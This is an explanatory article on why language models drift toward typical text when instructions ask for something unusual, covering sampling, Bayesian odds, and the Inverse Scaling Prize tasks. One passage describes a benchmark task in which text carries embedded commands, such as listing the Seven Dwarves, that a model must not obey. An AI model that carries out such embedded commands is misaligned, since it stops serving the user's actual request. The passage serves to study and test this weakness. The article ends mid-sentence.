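# The pull toward typical text in language models and its conflict with unusual instructions

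## How a language model turns a prompt into text

A large language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and estimates what comes next. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models, as do many tools that write code, reports and stories. Developers train the models on an enormous amount of existing writing, most of which follows the conventions of a genre. For example, recipes list their ingredients first, fairy tales end happily, and scientific papers open with an abstract. Users often ask for text that breaks such conventions, and whether the conventions interfere with the request depends partly on how a model produces text.

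### Tokens and their probabilities

Models work with tokens, which are common words or pieces of rarer ones. "Apple" can be a single token, while "unbelievable" may split into "un", "believ" and "able" (Liu, 2026, *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*). Developers fix the list of tokens before training starts, usually by byte-pair encoding. This procedure finds the pair of neighbouring symbols that occurs most often in a sample of text, adds the pair to the list as a new symbol, and repeats. In a toy example from *Large Language Models* (Baptista, Stuart and Tran, 2026), the string "abcababc" becomes "dcddc" when "d" replaces "ab", and then "ede" when "e" replaces "dc". On real text the list grows to tens of thousands of tokens.

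Given the text so far, the model computes a score for every token on the list and converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one. In the standard textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) use the example "So long and thanks for" and pretend that only four words could follow. "All" gets a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. The software picks one of them, adds it to the end of the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. If it picked "all", the most probable next word is "the", with a probability of 0.77.

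The probability of the two words together is the product, 0.44 × 0.77, or about 0.34. The same multiplication gives the probability of a text of any length:

P(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

Here x₁ is the first token, x₂ the second, and the upright bar means "given". Any long text has a tiny probability, so the number is useful mainly for comparing texts. Small differences between tokens compound. If each token in one 100-token passage is 10 per cent more probable than its counterpart in another, the first passage is nearly 14,000 times as probable.

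### The prompt as the start of a document

The prompt, meaning the text that a user types in, forms the start of a sequence of tokens that the model then continues. The prompt has no special channel into the model. Liu describes a language model as "at bottom, a machine for continuing text". An instruction can therefore affect the output only by changing the probabilities of the tokens that come after it.

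Predicting likely text is often enough to answer a prompt. After "Q: Who wrote 'The Origin of Species'? A:" a good model gives "Charles" a high probability, and then "Darwin", because the training text contains many lists of questions with their answers. But a likely continuation can fail to follow the prompt's instructions. Jurafsky and Martin reproduce two failures from early work on OpenAI's GPT models. Asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, the model produced a second request, to explain the theory of gravity to a six-year-old. Asked to translate "The small dog" into French, it wrote in English that the small dog crossed the road. The first output is useless as an answer, but it is a sensible guess about how the document continues, since a line that sets a task often appears in a list of tasks.

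Chat assistants use the same mechanism. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes how software formats a conversation as a transcript between a user and an assistant, and the model fills in the assistant's turns. An early version needed no extra training. Its developers put fourteen sample conversations with a helpful assistant before the user's request, which made a helpful reply the most likely continuation.

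An example with invented numbers shows how an instruction shifts the probabilities. The prompt is "Write the last line of a fairy tale. Make it a sad one." Suppose only three continuations are possible.

| Continuation | Probability without "Make it a sad one" | Chance that this request comes before such a line | Probability with the request |
|---|---|---|---|
| And they all lived happily ever after. | 0.90 | 0.02 | 0.24 |
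| And nobody in the village ever saw them again. | 0.08 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| And in the morning it rained on the empty castle. | 0.02 | 0.50 | 0.13 |

The first column of numbers is the prior, the probability that the model gives each text before it takes the instruction into account. The second column measures how well the instruction fits each line. The last column follows from Bayes' rule, which multiplies the two and divides by the total so that the results add up to one. The request fits the second line thirty times better than the first, but the happy ending still has a probability of about one in four because its prior was so much higher. With a more lopsided prior (0.99 for the happy ending, 0.008 and 0.002 for the others), the same request would leave the happy ending with a probability of 0.77.

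*Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) makes the argument in this form. It claims only that a system trained to predict text should behave in some respects as if it computed a prior and a fit separately, not that it actually does so. McCoy and colleagues accept that, in principle, a happy line should have a zero in the middle column when the request is for a sad one, so its prior should make no difference. They expect the prior to matter anyway, because a trained network estimates the fit imperfectly and seldom arrives at exactly zero. On this account, the prior should have the strongest pull where the model estimates the fit worst, and requests that hardly ever occur in the training text are a natural place to look for this effect.

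### Choosing one token

The model assigns probabilities to possible next tokens, and a separate rule picks one. The simplest rule, greedy choice, always picks the most probable token, so the same prompt produces the same text every time. Jurafsky and Martin describe this text as generic and often repetitive. Greedy choice also does not guarantee the most probable text overall. Baptista and colleagues point out that a less probable token now can lead to much more probable ones later, and greedy choice never revises an earlier choice.

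The usual alternative is sampling, which draws a token at random according to the probabilities. If we treat each line in the fairy-tale example as a single choice, the greedy rule always returns the second line, while sampling returns the happy ending in about one run out of four. A single output is therefore weak evidence about what a model tends to do. However, the list also contains thousands of unsuitable tokens. Each is very improbable, but together they come up often enough in sampling to produce strange sentences.

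A setting called temperature controls how strongly the choice favors high-scoring words. The software divides every score by the temperature before converting the scores into probabilities. In the "So long and thanks for" example, "all" has a probability of 0.44 at a temperature of 1. This rises to 0.59 at 0.5 and to 0.95 at 0.1, which is close to greedy choice. At 10, the four words are almost level, between 0.23 and 0.27. A higher temperature adds variety but never changes the order of the candidates, so if the model ranks the conventional word above the requested one, it does so at every temperature.

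### The stages of training

In pretraining, the model predicts each next token in a very large body of text, and an algorithm adjusts the network's weights (its internal numbers) to give the token that actually came next a higher probability. Meta trained its Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion tokens this way. The penalty for each prediction is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token, and the average penalty is lowest when the model's probabilities match those of the training text. Pretraining therefore produces a base model, which has been trained only to reproduce what is usual in that text.

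Everything after that is post-training. Instruction tuning continues the same next-token training on pairs of requests and good answers, but scores the model only on the answers. In preference training, people or another model pick the better of two answers. Training then makes answers like the chosen ones more probable, with a penalty for moving too far from the earlier model.

The kind of reinforcement learning now common uses tasks where a program can check the result, such as the final number in a mathematics problem, and strengthens whatever produced a correct answer. Some of these checks are on the form of the text. Jurafsky and Martin give the example of an essay on aluminium cans that must contain three particular keywords and run to more than 30 sentences. Models trained this way have had direct practice at meeting stated requirements, at least those a program can verify.

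The same stage trains models to reason before answering by writing out intermediate steps. Those steps become part of the text that the answer continues. They can repeat an unusual requirement just before the answer begins, which may help the model follow it.

Fairly light post-training can be enough to make a model follow instructions. Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, trained two models of about 7 billion parameters on answers without the requests that prompted them. The models still followed requests. In comparisons judged by another language model, their answers beat those of conventionally instruction-tuned versions more than 40 per cent of the time. Parity would be 50 per cent, and the base models without this training won less than 10 per cent of the time.

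The group then tried a cruder method, combining a base model's probabilities with three hand-written rules: end the answer sooner, avoid a short list of tokens, and do not reuse words. This combination won about 24 per cent of comparisons. The models were small by present standards, and the test requests were general rather than chosen to be odd. Still, the base model's probabilities seem to have already contained a good part of the connection between a request and a suitable answer.

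### How later tokens draw on the prompt

A prompt influences the hundredth or the thousandth token of an answer through a mechanism called attention. For each new token, the network compares the current position with every earlier one and gives each earlier position a score. It converts the scores into positive weights that sum to one:

weight of position j = exp(score of j) ÷ sum of exp(score) over all earlier positions

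The network then uses these weights to average the information stored at those positions, and adds the result to what it holds for the current position. Baptista and colleagues note that the weights form a probability distribution, so if the word "sad" in the fairy-tale prompt receives a weight of 0.6, all the other tokens share the remaining 0.4. A model repeats this operation through many layers with different learned scores, so no single set of weights shows everything that influenced a token. The earlier positions include the model's own output as well as the prompt, so as an answer grows, the prompt shares the same fixed total with more and more text.

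### When the request is rare

McCoy and colleagues tested their argument on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the leading OpenAI models of 2023, using tasks that have a common and a rare version. One task was to decode a cipher that moves every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. People on internet forums use a shift of 13 to hide spoilers, so the training text contains many examples. A shift of 12 is no harder to undo, but it is over 100 times less common. GPT-4 correctly decoded "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" from a shift of 13. From a shift of 12, it wrongly produced "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet," which is fluent English but has little to do with the letters in the prompt.

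Other tasks showed the same tendency. GPT-4 translated sentences into the usual form of Pig Latin with 42 per cent accuracy and into a rare variant with 23 per cent. Even within a single task, accuracy also depended on how probable the correct answer was. GPT-4 correctly reversed the order of a list of words 97 per cent of the time when the result was a natural sentence and 53 per cent when it was a jumble.

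These models are now old, and the experiments mostly had them answer without step-by-step reasoning. McCoy and colleagues claimed only that rare tasks and improbable answers are harder for such models, not impossible, and they acknowledged that better prompting raises accuracy considerably. Their tasks were also short, with one correct answer each. A long story or report takes thousands of tokens, and at nearly every one the genre makes some continuations more probable than others. This raises the question of whether a model follows the request or the genre when the request is rare in the training text.

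## What counts as a typical document, and what the claim predicts

Detective stories almost always reveal the culprit. Suppose a user asks for one that doesn't, and the model names the murderer anyway. The model seems to have fallen back on a typical detective story. "Typical" can mean at least four things here, and they lead to different expectations about what a model will write.

A typical text can be the single most probable sequence of tokens. It can be a representative sample, like a story picked at random from a large library. It can be one of the many texts that belong to the most common kind of document in the training data. Or it can be the model's default, such as what the finished assistant writes when the user asks only for a detective story.

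### The most probable text is rarely a typical sample

*Locally Typical Sampling* (Meister, Pimentel and colleagues, 2022) uses the example of a coin that lands heads 60 per cent of the time. If we toss it 100 times, the most probable sequence is 100 heads, because heads is more likely on every toss. That sequence is about 11 million times as probable as any particular sequence of 60 heads and 40 tails, but its probability is still less than 1 in 10²², so in practice nobody will ever see it. There are about 10²⁸ sequences with exactly 60 heads, and together they account for 8 per cent of runs of 100 tosses. About 97 per cent of runs have between 50 and 70 heads.

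Information theory has a precise name for the sequences that do turn up. The typical set contains every sequence y of length T for which

| −(1/T) log₂ p(y) − H | < ε

Here p(y) is the probability of the sequence, ε is a small tolerance, and H is the entropy, which measures how unpredictable each toss is on average. For this coin, H is 0.97 bits. The run of 100 heads comes to 0.74 bits per toss, so it falls outside the typical set unless ε is large. As the sequences get longer, the typical set contains nearly all the probability.

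The most probable text can be very odd. Meister and colleagues cite translation experiments in which the most probable output was usually an empty string. However, *Making the Most of your Model* (2024) notes that the most probable output can be typical if the entropy is extremely low. This applies to the answer to "What is the capital of France?" but not to a long story.

The same arithmetic applies to genre conventions. If a detective story involves 20 independent choices, such as the setting and the number of suspects, and 80 per cent of stories make the usual choice on each, then only about 1 per cent make the usual choice on all 20. The average story departs from convention four times. Real choices depend on one another, so the true share would be higher, but a story that follows every convention is still unusual.

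### Why a single template needs sharpening

If the software draws each token according to the model's probabilities, the resulting text is an exact random draw from the model's distribution over whole texts. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (Aboulalaâ, 2026) derives this from the product rule. So if a model has learned that 0.5 per cent of detective stories leave the culprit unnamed, 0.5 per cent of the detective stories sampled from it will too. Its stories will also vary as much as those it learned from, to the extent that it learned them accurately. Outputs will gather around one template only if something sharpens the distribution, by moving probability from the less likely options to the more likely ones.

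A low temperature does this, because it raises the ratio of any two probabilities to the power of 1 divided by the temperature. At a temperature of 0.5, the coin lands heads 69 per cent of the time. At 0.1, it lands heads 98 per cent of the time, and about 18 per cent of runs are 100 heads in a row.

Most chat systems also sharpen by truncation, discarding the least probable tokens before each draw to keep out unsuitable ones. According to Aboulalaâ, DeepSeek reports using a temperature of 0.6 in its web interface and keeping only the most probable tokens that together make up 95 per cent of the probability. The makers of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini do not disclose their settings.

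Post-training can sharpen the distribution as well. In *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025) had models with up to 72 billion parameters continue encyclopedia articles, stories and computer programs. When they sampled base models without sharpening, the next-token probabilities became more spread out as the text grew, but the models' predictions of human text stayed about as accurate throughout. This probably happens because each odd token becomes part of the text the model continues, so small errors build up. Lower temperatures and instruction tuning both reduced the spread but made the text less diverse, and the largest instruction-tuned models ended up with too little spread.

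Long output sampled without sharpening from a base model therefore tends to drift away from ordinary text. The similarity among generated stories must have another cause, such as sampling settings or post-training.

### Filling a gap is different from an override

A model asked only to "Write a detective story" breaks no instruction by revealing the culprit. The request doesn't specify an ending, so the model uses its default. If the user had asked for the culprit to stay unrevealed, the same ending would be a case of the default overriding an instruction. "Write an unusual detective story" falls between these cases, since a story could reveal the culprit and be unusual in another way.

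In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) studied how models fill gaps in prompts. They collected 60 plausible requirements for three tasks (explaining code, giving travel advice and describing products) and left some out of each prompt. In 41 per cent of cases, the outputs met an unstated requirement more than 98 per cent of the time. The share of such cases was 71 per cent for requirements about format but only 23 per cent for those that apply in particular circumstances, such as warning a traveller about the weather.

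These defaults can change from one version of a model to the next. When a prompt did not ask for text that was easy to skim, the August 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o was 48 per cent less likely to produce it than the May version. A model's default is therefore a poor guide to which form is most common in the training text. A strong default also does not prove that the model would override a request for something else, which can only be tested by making such a request.

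### The odds of following an unusual request

The Bayesian argument that McCoy and colleagues apply to language models is easier to use with odds than with probabilities. Odds compare the chance that something happens with the chance that it does not, so a probability of 0.5 per cent is odds of 1 to 199. Bayes' rule then becomes a multiplication:

odds of compliance = prior odds × weight of the instruction

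The weight is how many times more often this instruction would come before a text that obeys it than before one that does not. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into a sum, so the log-odds of compliance are the log of the prior odds plus the log of the weight.

Suppose that 1 detective story in 200 leaves the culprit unrevealed, and that the user's instruction has a weight of 2,000. The odds of compliance are then 2,000 to 199, a probability of about 91 per cent. Now suppose the instruction has only half that weight on the logarithmic scale, perhaps because the model handles negative instructions poorly. Its weight is then the square root of 2,000, about 45, and the probability of compliance drops to 18 per cent. The instruction still makes an unrevealed culprit about 37 times as common as it would otherwise be, but most of the stories reveal the culprit.

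The table repeats the calculation for requests that are more and less common. All of the numbers are invented.

| Share of such stories before the instruction | Compliance at a weight of 2,000 | Compliance at half the log-weight |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 99% | 70% |
| 0.5% | 91% | 18% |
| 0.05% | 50% | 2% |

In this model, the prior can override an instruction without any sharpening if it favours typical text strongly enough to outweigh the instruction. Sharpening makes the likelier outcome likelier still. If it squares the odds, compliance of 91 per cent rises to 99 per cent, while compliance of 18 per cent falls to 5 per cent. A lower temperature could therefore increase compliance with some unusual requests and reduce it with others.

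There is some evidence that real models behave roughly like this. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) fitted the additive log-odds formula to a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. They gave the model prompts containing up to 128 sample exchanges in which the assistant answered in character, for example as a narcissist, and measured how likely it was to answer the next yes-or-no question in the same character.

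The first few examples barely changed the probability, which then rose steeply and levelled off. A sum of log-odds produces this S-shaped curve, although each extra example counted for less than the one before. The fitted formula's predictions correlated at 0.98 with results that Bigelow and colleagues had held back from the fitting. This is good support for the formula when the prompt's evidence consists of examples and each answer is a single word, but a written instruction about the plot of a long story may work differently.

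Liu, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *The Direction of Ignorance*, looked for a prior inside the network. They showed that a model's next-token probabilities split into two factors:

probability of a token ∝ (its frequency in the training text)^λ × its fit with the context

The exponent λ measures how heavily the model relies on word frequency. It was smaller after "In the Louvre, we can find the" than after the vaguer "In this world, we can find the". It fell as the model processed more of a coherent article, stayed high when the researchers shuffled the words, and jumped back up when they switched to a different article partway through. So λ depended on how informative the context was, and length alone did not lower it. It was also generally lower in larger models and in models trained to reason. But λ only concerns how common individual words are, and a model could stop relying on word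 frequency and still predict that every detective story will end with a solution.

*Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) argues that a Bayesian model is useful even for a system that only roughly follows it, because the system's departures from the model show what still needs explaining.

### The comparison with regression to the mean

People often describe the pull as regression to the mean, but the mean can be far from the most likely result. For the coin, the mean is 60 heads, while the most likely sequence has 100. Wikipedia's *Signs of AI writing* says that generated text "tends to regress to the mean", and explains this as a tendency toward the most statistically likely result. In its example, the inventor of the first train-coupling device becomes "a revolutionary titan of industry". Lit Hub's *Here's a handy guide to help you spot AI writing*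 brought the comparison to a wider readership.

In statistics, regression to the mean is a consequence of luck. Suppose the average score on a test is 100, and the correlation between two sittings is 0.8. Students who scored 130 the first time will average about 124 the second time:

expected second score = 100 + 0.8 × (130 − 100) = 124

Some of those students were lucky on the first test, and their luck did not repeat on the second. Nothing pulls their ability toward the average. The effect also works in reverse, so students who scored 130 on the second test averaged about 124 on the first. Scores across the whole class are equally spread out on both tests.

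The comparison holds up well for unreliable evidence. The best estimate of a student's ability lies between the test score and the class average, and closer to the average when the test is less reliable. Likewise, in the odds model, the prior counts for more when the instruction is unclear.

The comparison with regression to the mean fits less well in two other respects. Regression to the mean leaves the overall spread unchanged, whereas sharpening makes texts more alike. Test scores can also land partway between two values, but a story either reveals its culprit or does not, so compliance of 18 per cent means that 18 stories in 100 do what the user asked and the other 82 do not.

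Ordinary regression to the mean affects people who use and test models. Someone who generates ten stories, keeps the most original one and runs the prompt again will probably get a more conventional story. A researcher who picks the prompts with the worst failures, adds a reminder and tries again will probably see an improvement even if the reminder does nothing. A fair test of a remedy needs a comparison group of prompts that are rerun without it.

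### Other reasons why an instruction fails

A model may name the murderer in a story against the user's wishes because the prompt contains too many rules rather than because of the genre. Yang and colleagues found that compliance with stated requirements fell by up to 19 per cent as they increased the number of requirements in a prompt from 1 to 19.

The instruction may also lose influence as the text after it grows, which people loosely call forgetting. Or the model may copy its own earlier text, so one early slip can lead to others. *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models* (2026) studies how a sentence already in the context becomes more likely to appear again.

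Some instructions are ambiguous. For example, a story might satisfy an instruction to leave the culprit unrevealed if the reader learns the truth but the police never do. A model may settle on one reading without showing doubt. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) mentions an earlier test in which models showed little uncertainty when they interpreted underspecified sentences.

Finally, small errors add up. If a story has 100 points at which it could give the culprit away, and the model avoids doing so 99 per cent of the time at each, only 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37 per cent, of stories will have no fault. This assumes that the errors are independent and equally likely throughout. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the calculation around to find how many steps a model can complete before its chance of a perfect run falls to a chosen level s:

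number of steps ≈ ln(s) ÷ ln(accuracy per step)

If each step is 99 per cent accurate, the chance of a perfect run falls to one half after about 69 steps. At 99.9 per cent, this takes about 693 steps, so a small gain in reliability can make a large difference to long texts.

Sinha and colleagues also tested whether accuracy stays constant. They gave models a list of words with a number for each, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total. Most models were almost perfect on the first turn, but even the best in this experiment, a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs.

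To find out why, the researchers rewrote the earlier turns of the conversation. Even with no errors in the history, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start, so length alone did some harm. When they inserted errors, accuracy fell further. The inserted errors affected larger models too, but not models that reasoned before answering. Keeping a running total has no genre to follow, so these results show that a long output can go wrong without any pull toward a standard form.

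### The direction of the errors

Researchers can tell these explanations apart by looking at what the model writes when it fails and which requests fail most often. If the prior is responsible, failures should match the genre's default and become more common as the requested form becomes rarer. Random slips should depart from the request in many different ways.

In one example of such evidence, Ku and colleagues report that GPT-4 counted the letters in a list correctly 97 per cent of the time when the answer was 30 but only 17 per cent when it was 29, a number that people write less often. McCoy and colleagues give a case where the correct answer was 29 and GPT-4 answered 30. A pull toward the more common number would produce an error in this direction, but a single wrong answer could also be a simple miscount.

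In another of their examples, however, GPT-4 got a rare task wrong without giving the familiar answer. They asked it to multiply 328 by 7/5 and add 31, a rare variant of the formula for converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, which multiplies by 9/5 and adds 32. The correct answer is 490.2, and the familiar formula would give 622.4. GPT-4 answered 457.6. A lack of practice with the rare formula would explain this error better than a pull toward the familiar one.

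*Thinking Fast, Thinking Wrong* (2026) applies a similar check to questions about whether a policy raised an outcome, lowered it or made no significant difference. In one group of cases where the correct answer was an increase, 72 per cent of the wrong answers were "decrease", which fits a model that relies on an intuitive but mistaken idea of cause and effect. Taking a majority vote over ten runs raised accuracy on the counter-intuitive cases in that group only from 69 to 72 per cent, whereas random errors would mostly have cancelled out. The pattern depended on the prompt. When the model was told to act as an expert, 65 per cent of its errors were "no significant change".

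Forgetting is harder to rule out, because a model that has lost the instruction will also write its default. Comparing failure rates for common and rare forms can help distinguish forgetting from the pull of the prior. Suppose the model forgets the instruction completely in one run out of five and follows it in the rest. The failure rate would then be 19 per cent for a form with a prior share of 5 per cent, and 20 per cent for a form with a share of 0.05 per cent. In the odds model, with an instruction weight of 2,000, failures rise from 1 per cent to 50 per cent over the same range. Partial forgetting is different, since it lowers the instruction's weight and so increases the prior's influence.

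A good experiment would also include a requirement unrelated to the genre's conventions, such as an even house number for the detective. If the model breaks that rule as often as it reveals the culprit, the genre's conventions are probably not the cause.

### Predictions

The odds model and its rivals lead to different expectations on four points that experiments can check.

- Compliance should fall as the requested form becomes rarer, even when the common and rare forms are equally easy to write. The fall should be slow at first and then steep.
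- Model size could work in either direction. A larger model may interpret the instruction better, which increases its weight, but it may also learn the usual form more exactly, which makes the prior more lopsided. If the prior gains more than the instruction does, larger models will comply less often.
- In a long text, an instruction that loses weight should produce drift toward the default in particular. Simple accumulation of errors predicts the same failure rate at the ninetieth point as at the tenth. Text that the model has already written in the unusual form should help it continue that way, so a story that starts well may become more reliable as it goes on.
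- If the pull comes from pretraining, base models should show it, and the default should match the most common form in the training text. If it comes from post-training, the default may be a form that is uncommon there. Instruction tuning could also give instructions more weight while sharpening the distribution, in which case a model would follow unusual requests more often even as its answers to ordinary ones became more alike.

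## Tests in which memorized text competes with an instruction

In the odds model, an instruction is most likely to fail where the prior most strongly favors one continuation, and memorized text has some of the most lopsided priors. Almost every training document that contains "Absence makes the heart grow" continues with "fonder". Researchers can ask for a different word and check whether the model supplies it. The best-known tests of this kind came from a public contest for tasks on which larger models do worse.

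### The Inverse Scaling Prize

More training compute, used for a larger network or more text, usually improves a model's results. In inverse scaling, performance on a task gets worse as training compute grows. This suggests that learning to predict text can teach a model the wrong behaviour for some tasks.

*Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) describes the contest. Entrants sent in 99 submissions over two rounds, and 11 won third prizes of $5,000 each. The organizers awarded no second or grand prizes, partly because the entries had not shown that the failures had serious practical consequences. They ran the tasks on several series of models, with training compute from about 10¹⁸ to 10²³ operations. Most were base models. Some were private, so entrants could not pick examples to suit those models.

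The table shows one shortened prompt from each of four winning tasks. Hired workers answered a sample of at least 50 questions per task, and on these four they always agreed with the official answer.

| Task | Prompt | Requested | Usual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resisting Correction | Repeat the input: We suspect that larger language models will follow prios over directions. | prios | priors |
| Memo Trap | Write a quote that ends in the word "heavy": Absence makes the heart grow | heavy | fonder |
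| Redefine | Redefine π as 462. What is the first digit of π? | 4 | 3 |
| Pattern Match Suppression | Alternate between A and B for six symbols, but end unexpectedly: A, B, A, B, A, | A | B |

Software scored the models on the probabilities they gave the two options, rescaled to add up to one, rather than on text they wrote. Suppose the requested word is "heavy" and a model gives it a probability of 0.04, but gives "fonder" 0.06. The rescaled values are 0.40 and 0.60, so the answer counts as wrong. Accuracy is the share of questions on which the requested option has the higher probability, and guessing would score 50 per cent. A model with this 60–40 split on every question would score zero, even though sampling between the two options would produce the requested word 40 per cent of the time. A small change in probabilities can therefore cause a large change in accuracy.

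On Resisting Correction, small models typically repeated the misspelled word, while larger ones corrected it more often. On Memo Trap, which gave the most consistent results, accuracy fell with every increase in model size in most series, and GPT-4 scored below chance and below every GPT-3 model. The Redefine results were noisier, but in every series the largest model did worse than the smallest, and in more than half of them it scored at or below chance.

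McKenzie and colleagues attribute these three results to a strong prior. When the training text conflicts with the prompt, larger models seem to rely more on the training text. They also cite earlier work in which making a model ten times larger led it to memorize roughly 19 per cent more of the training data. In the odds model, this means that the prior grew faster with model size than the weight of the instruction did.

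But a small model could score well without understanding the instruction. In all three tasks, the prompt contains the requested word, or a number that starts with the requested digit. A model that tends to repeat recent words would choose "heavy" without connecting it to the request. Some of the decline may come from larger models repeating recent words less often.

Inverse scaling on Resisting Correction was stronger in two series of post-trained models. OpenAI had trained one, a series of GPT-3 models, further on highly rated outputs, and Anthropic had trained the other with RLHF, a form of preference training. Human raters probably prefer correct spelling, which might explain the result. However, the organizers gave the Anthropic models plain prompts instead of the dialogue format they were meant to receive, which may have affected those models' scores.

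### A strong prior or an easier task?

In Pattern Match Suppression, the usual answer comes from a pattern in the prompt rather than from a famous quotation. Almost all the larger models scored zero, although GPT-4 and the further-trained GPT-3 models got some questions right. The smallest models in most series also got some right, perhaps because they were worse at noticing the pattern. The word "unexpectedly" in the instruction is vague, since C would also be an unexpected ending, but the models could only choose between A and B.

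For this task, McKenzie and colleagues propose a different explanation, that the prompt resembles an easier "distractor task", in this case continuing a pattern. In their account, small models can do neither task and score near chance. Medium-sized models learn the easier one and score below chance. If still larger models learn to do what the prompt requests, accuracy recovers and the curve is U-shaped.

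The strong-prior explanation makes no firm prediction about very large models, which might learn when to rely on the prompt or might reproduce their training text ever more faithfully. It also overlaps with the distractor explanation, because finishing a famous quotation is easier than changing it. The distractor explanation differs in predicting that small models start near chance. On Redefine, every series started above chance, so the simple three-stage account does not fit that task well.

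In Prompt Injection, another winning task, the model had to repeat sentences without obeying any commands in them, such as an order to list the Seven Dwarves. Performance first improved with training compute and then got worse. McKenzie and colleagues put the task in their strong-prior group, but they suggest that performance declined because models got better at following instructions. The model's output fits a competing command better than it fits any memorized text.

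### Larger models and longer reasoning

In *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022) ran the same eleven tasks on Google's PaLM models. The largest had 540 billion parameters and about five times the training compute of any model in the contest. Six tasks, including Resisting Correction and Memo Trap, had U-shaped curves. Four, including Redefine and Pattern Match Suppression, still showed inverse scaling, and one improved throughout.

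McKenzie and colleagues point out that the larger PaLM models still did worse than the small ones on Resisting Correction and Memo Trap, so a U-shaped curve does not mean that the model has solved the task. But the reversals show that nobody could confidently extend the contest's downward curves to larger models.

Wei and colleagues also found that adding a single solved example to the prompt changed the four remaining cases of inverse scaling to U-shaped or flat scaling. Writing out the reasoning in the example helped further on most tasks. With the reasoning included, accuracy on Pattern Match Suppression rose with model size, and accuracy on Memo Trap improved for models of 8 billion parameters and up. Accuracy on Redefine improved by only about 6 percentage points, and only in the largest model.

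In the contest, however, the Anthropic, Gopher and Chinchilla base models at first got better at Resisting Correction as they were given more examples, then got worse with the two highest numbers of examples. McKenzie and colleagues describe this result as unexpected.

Models can also use more compute by reasoning longer before they answer. Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, gave nine of the prize tasks to Claude Sonnet 4, o4-mini and o3, and varied how long the models reasoned. Most results were flat or improved. With longer reasoning, all three models got better at Resisting Correction, and o3 and o4-mini also improved on Memo Trap. Claude Sonnet 4 did worse on Memo Trap with extended reasoning than without it, but reasoning even longer caused no further decline.

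These comparisons change only how long the same model reasons, so they don't show whether a larger model would do better or worse than a smaller one. They show that the old results do not reliably predict how current systems behave when allowed to reason at length.

Gema and colleagues also built new tasks on which models performed worse when they reasoned for longer. In one prompt, they mentioned an apple and an orange, added irrelevant mathematics, and asked how many fruits there were. Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from nearly 100 per cent to between 85 and 90 per cent as its reasoning grew longer.

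In another version, the researchers framed the easy question like a famous paradox. In one setup, o3 did better when the prompt contained more distracting material. They suggest that o3 associated the familiar framing with a difficult problem, and that the extra material made the framing harder to recognize. If so, familiar text can cause a reasoning model to misjudge the kind of problem, even when the model doesn't recite anything.

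### Newer versions of the tests

The 2023 curves remain the standard illustration of inverse scaling, and the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still uses them. Recent experiments mostly use related tasks. *Pitfalls of Scale* (Stringli, Lymperaiou and colleagues, 2025) extended Redefine by giving new values to physical constants and units of measure. Larger models performed worse and showed more false confidence. Changes to the prompt or the answer format affected the results but did not stop models from falling back on memorized values.

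The recent test most similar to Memo Trap uses proverbs. In *Easy to Complete, Hard to Choose*, Mensa, Zane and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models the beginnings of 100 Italian proverbs and asked them to choose the exact ending from five options. Four were false endings, and the fifth, "None of the other answers", was always correct. In an English example, the false endings for "Actions speak" are "prouder than swords", "at higher volume compared to speech", "quieter than words" and "when they do".

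The best model, o3, chose correctly 86 per cent of the time. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 73 per cent with reasoning and 46 per cent without it. Llama 4 Maverick scored 6 per cent, although it could complete 88 per cent of the proverbs from memory. Even the reasoning models did much better when the true ending was among the options.

When o3 chose wrongly, it picked the literal synonym 87 per cent of the time. Two other models often included the true ending in their written reasoning but failed to notice that it was missing from the list. Familiarity may have drawn the models toward the closest match, or they may have chosen it in a misguided attempt to help. Mensa and colleagues had to state in the prompt that the options contained no typing errors, because models often assumed the user had made a mistake.

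*The Riddle Riddle* (2026) found a similar trade-off with altered riddles, where memorizing the original predicted lower accuracy on the changed version.

Resisting Correction has a modern counterpart in models that transcribe text from images. *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?* (2026) tested whether such models silently repair misspelled words. Telling them to copy everything exactly, without corrections, reduced the effect by roughly 30 to 50 per cent. With this instruction, one 4-billion-parameter model's error rate on scrambled words fell from 2.04 to 1.07 per cent, but its error rate on unaltered text rose from 0.29 to 0.66 per cent.

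Some copying errors occur without any pull toward typical text. *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy* (2026) found failures even on random strings of two symbols, which have no familiar version that a model could produce instead. Training an 8-billion-parameter model further on the same kind of data did not fix the problem.

Long runs of a single character also cause copying errors. *Degradation of Language Models under Controlled Load* (2026) reports that Qwen3.5, when asked to copy 300 identical characters, produced 79,984 in one case and 224 in another. A test of the prior therefore needs a comparison with equally long text that has no conventional correction.

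Inverse scaling also has other causes. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) found it on 7.7 per cent of ordinary benchmark problems. The study attributes it to failures caused by the prompt, not to a basic lack of ability in larger models. Inverse scaling alone is therefore weak evidence that memorized text overrode an instruction.

### Improbable answers

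In the prize tasks, the instruction contradicts something familiar. McCoy and colleagues studied a less obvious conflict, in which the instruction is perfectly ordinary but the correct answer is an unlikely piece of text. They distinguished three probabilities that could affect accuracy:

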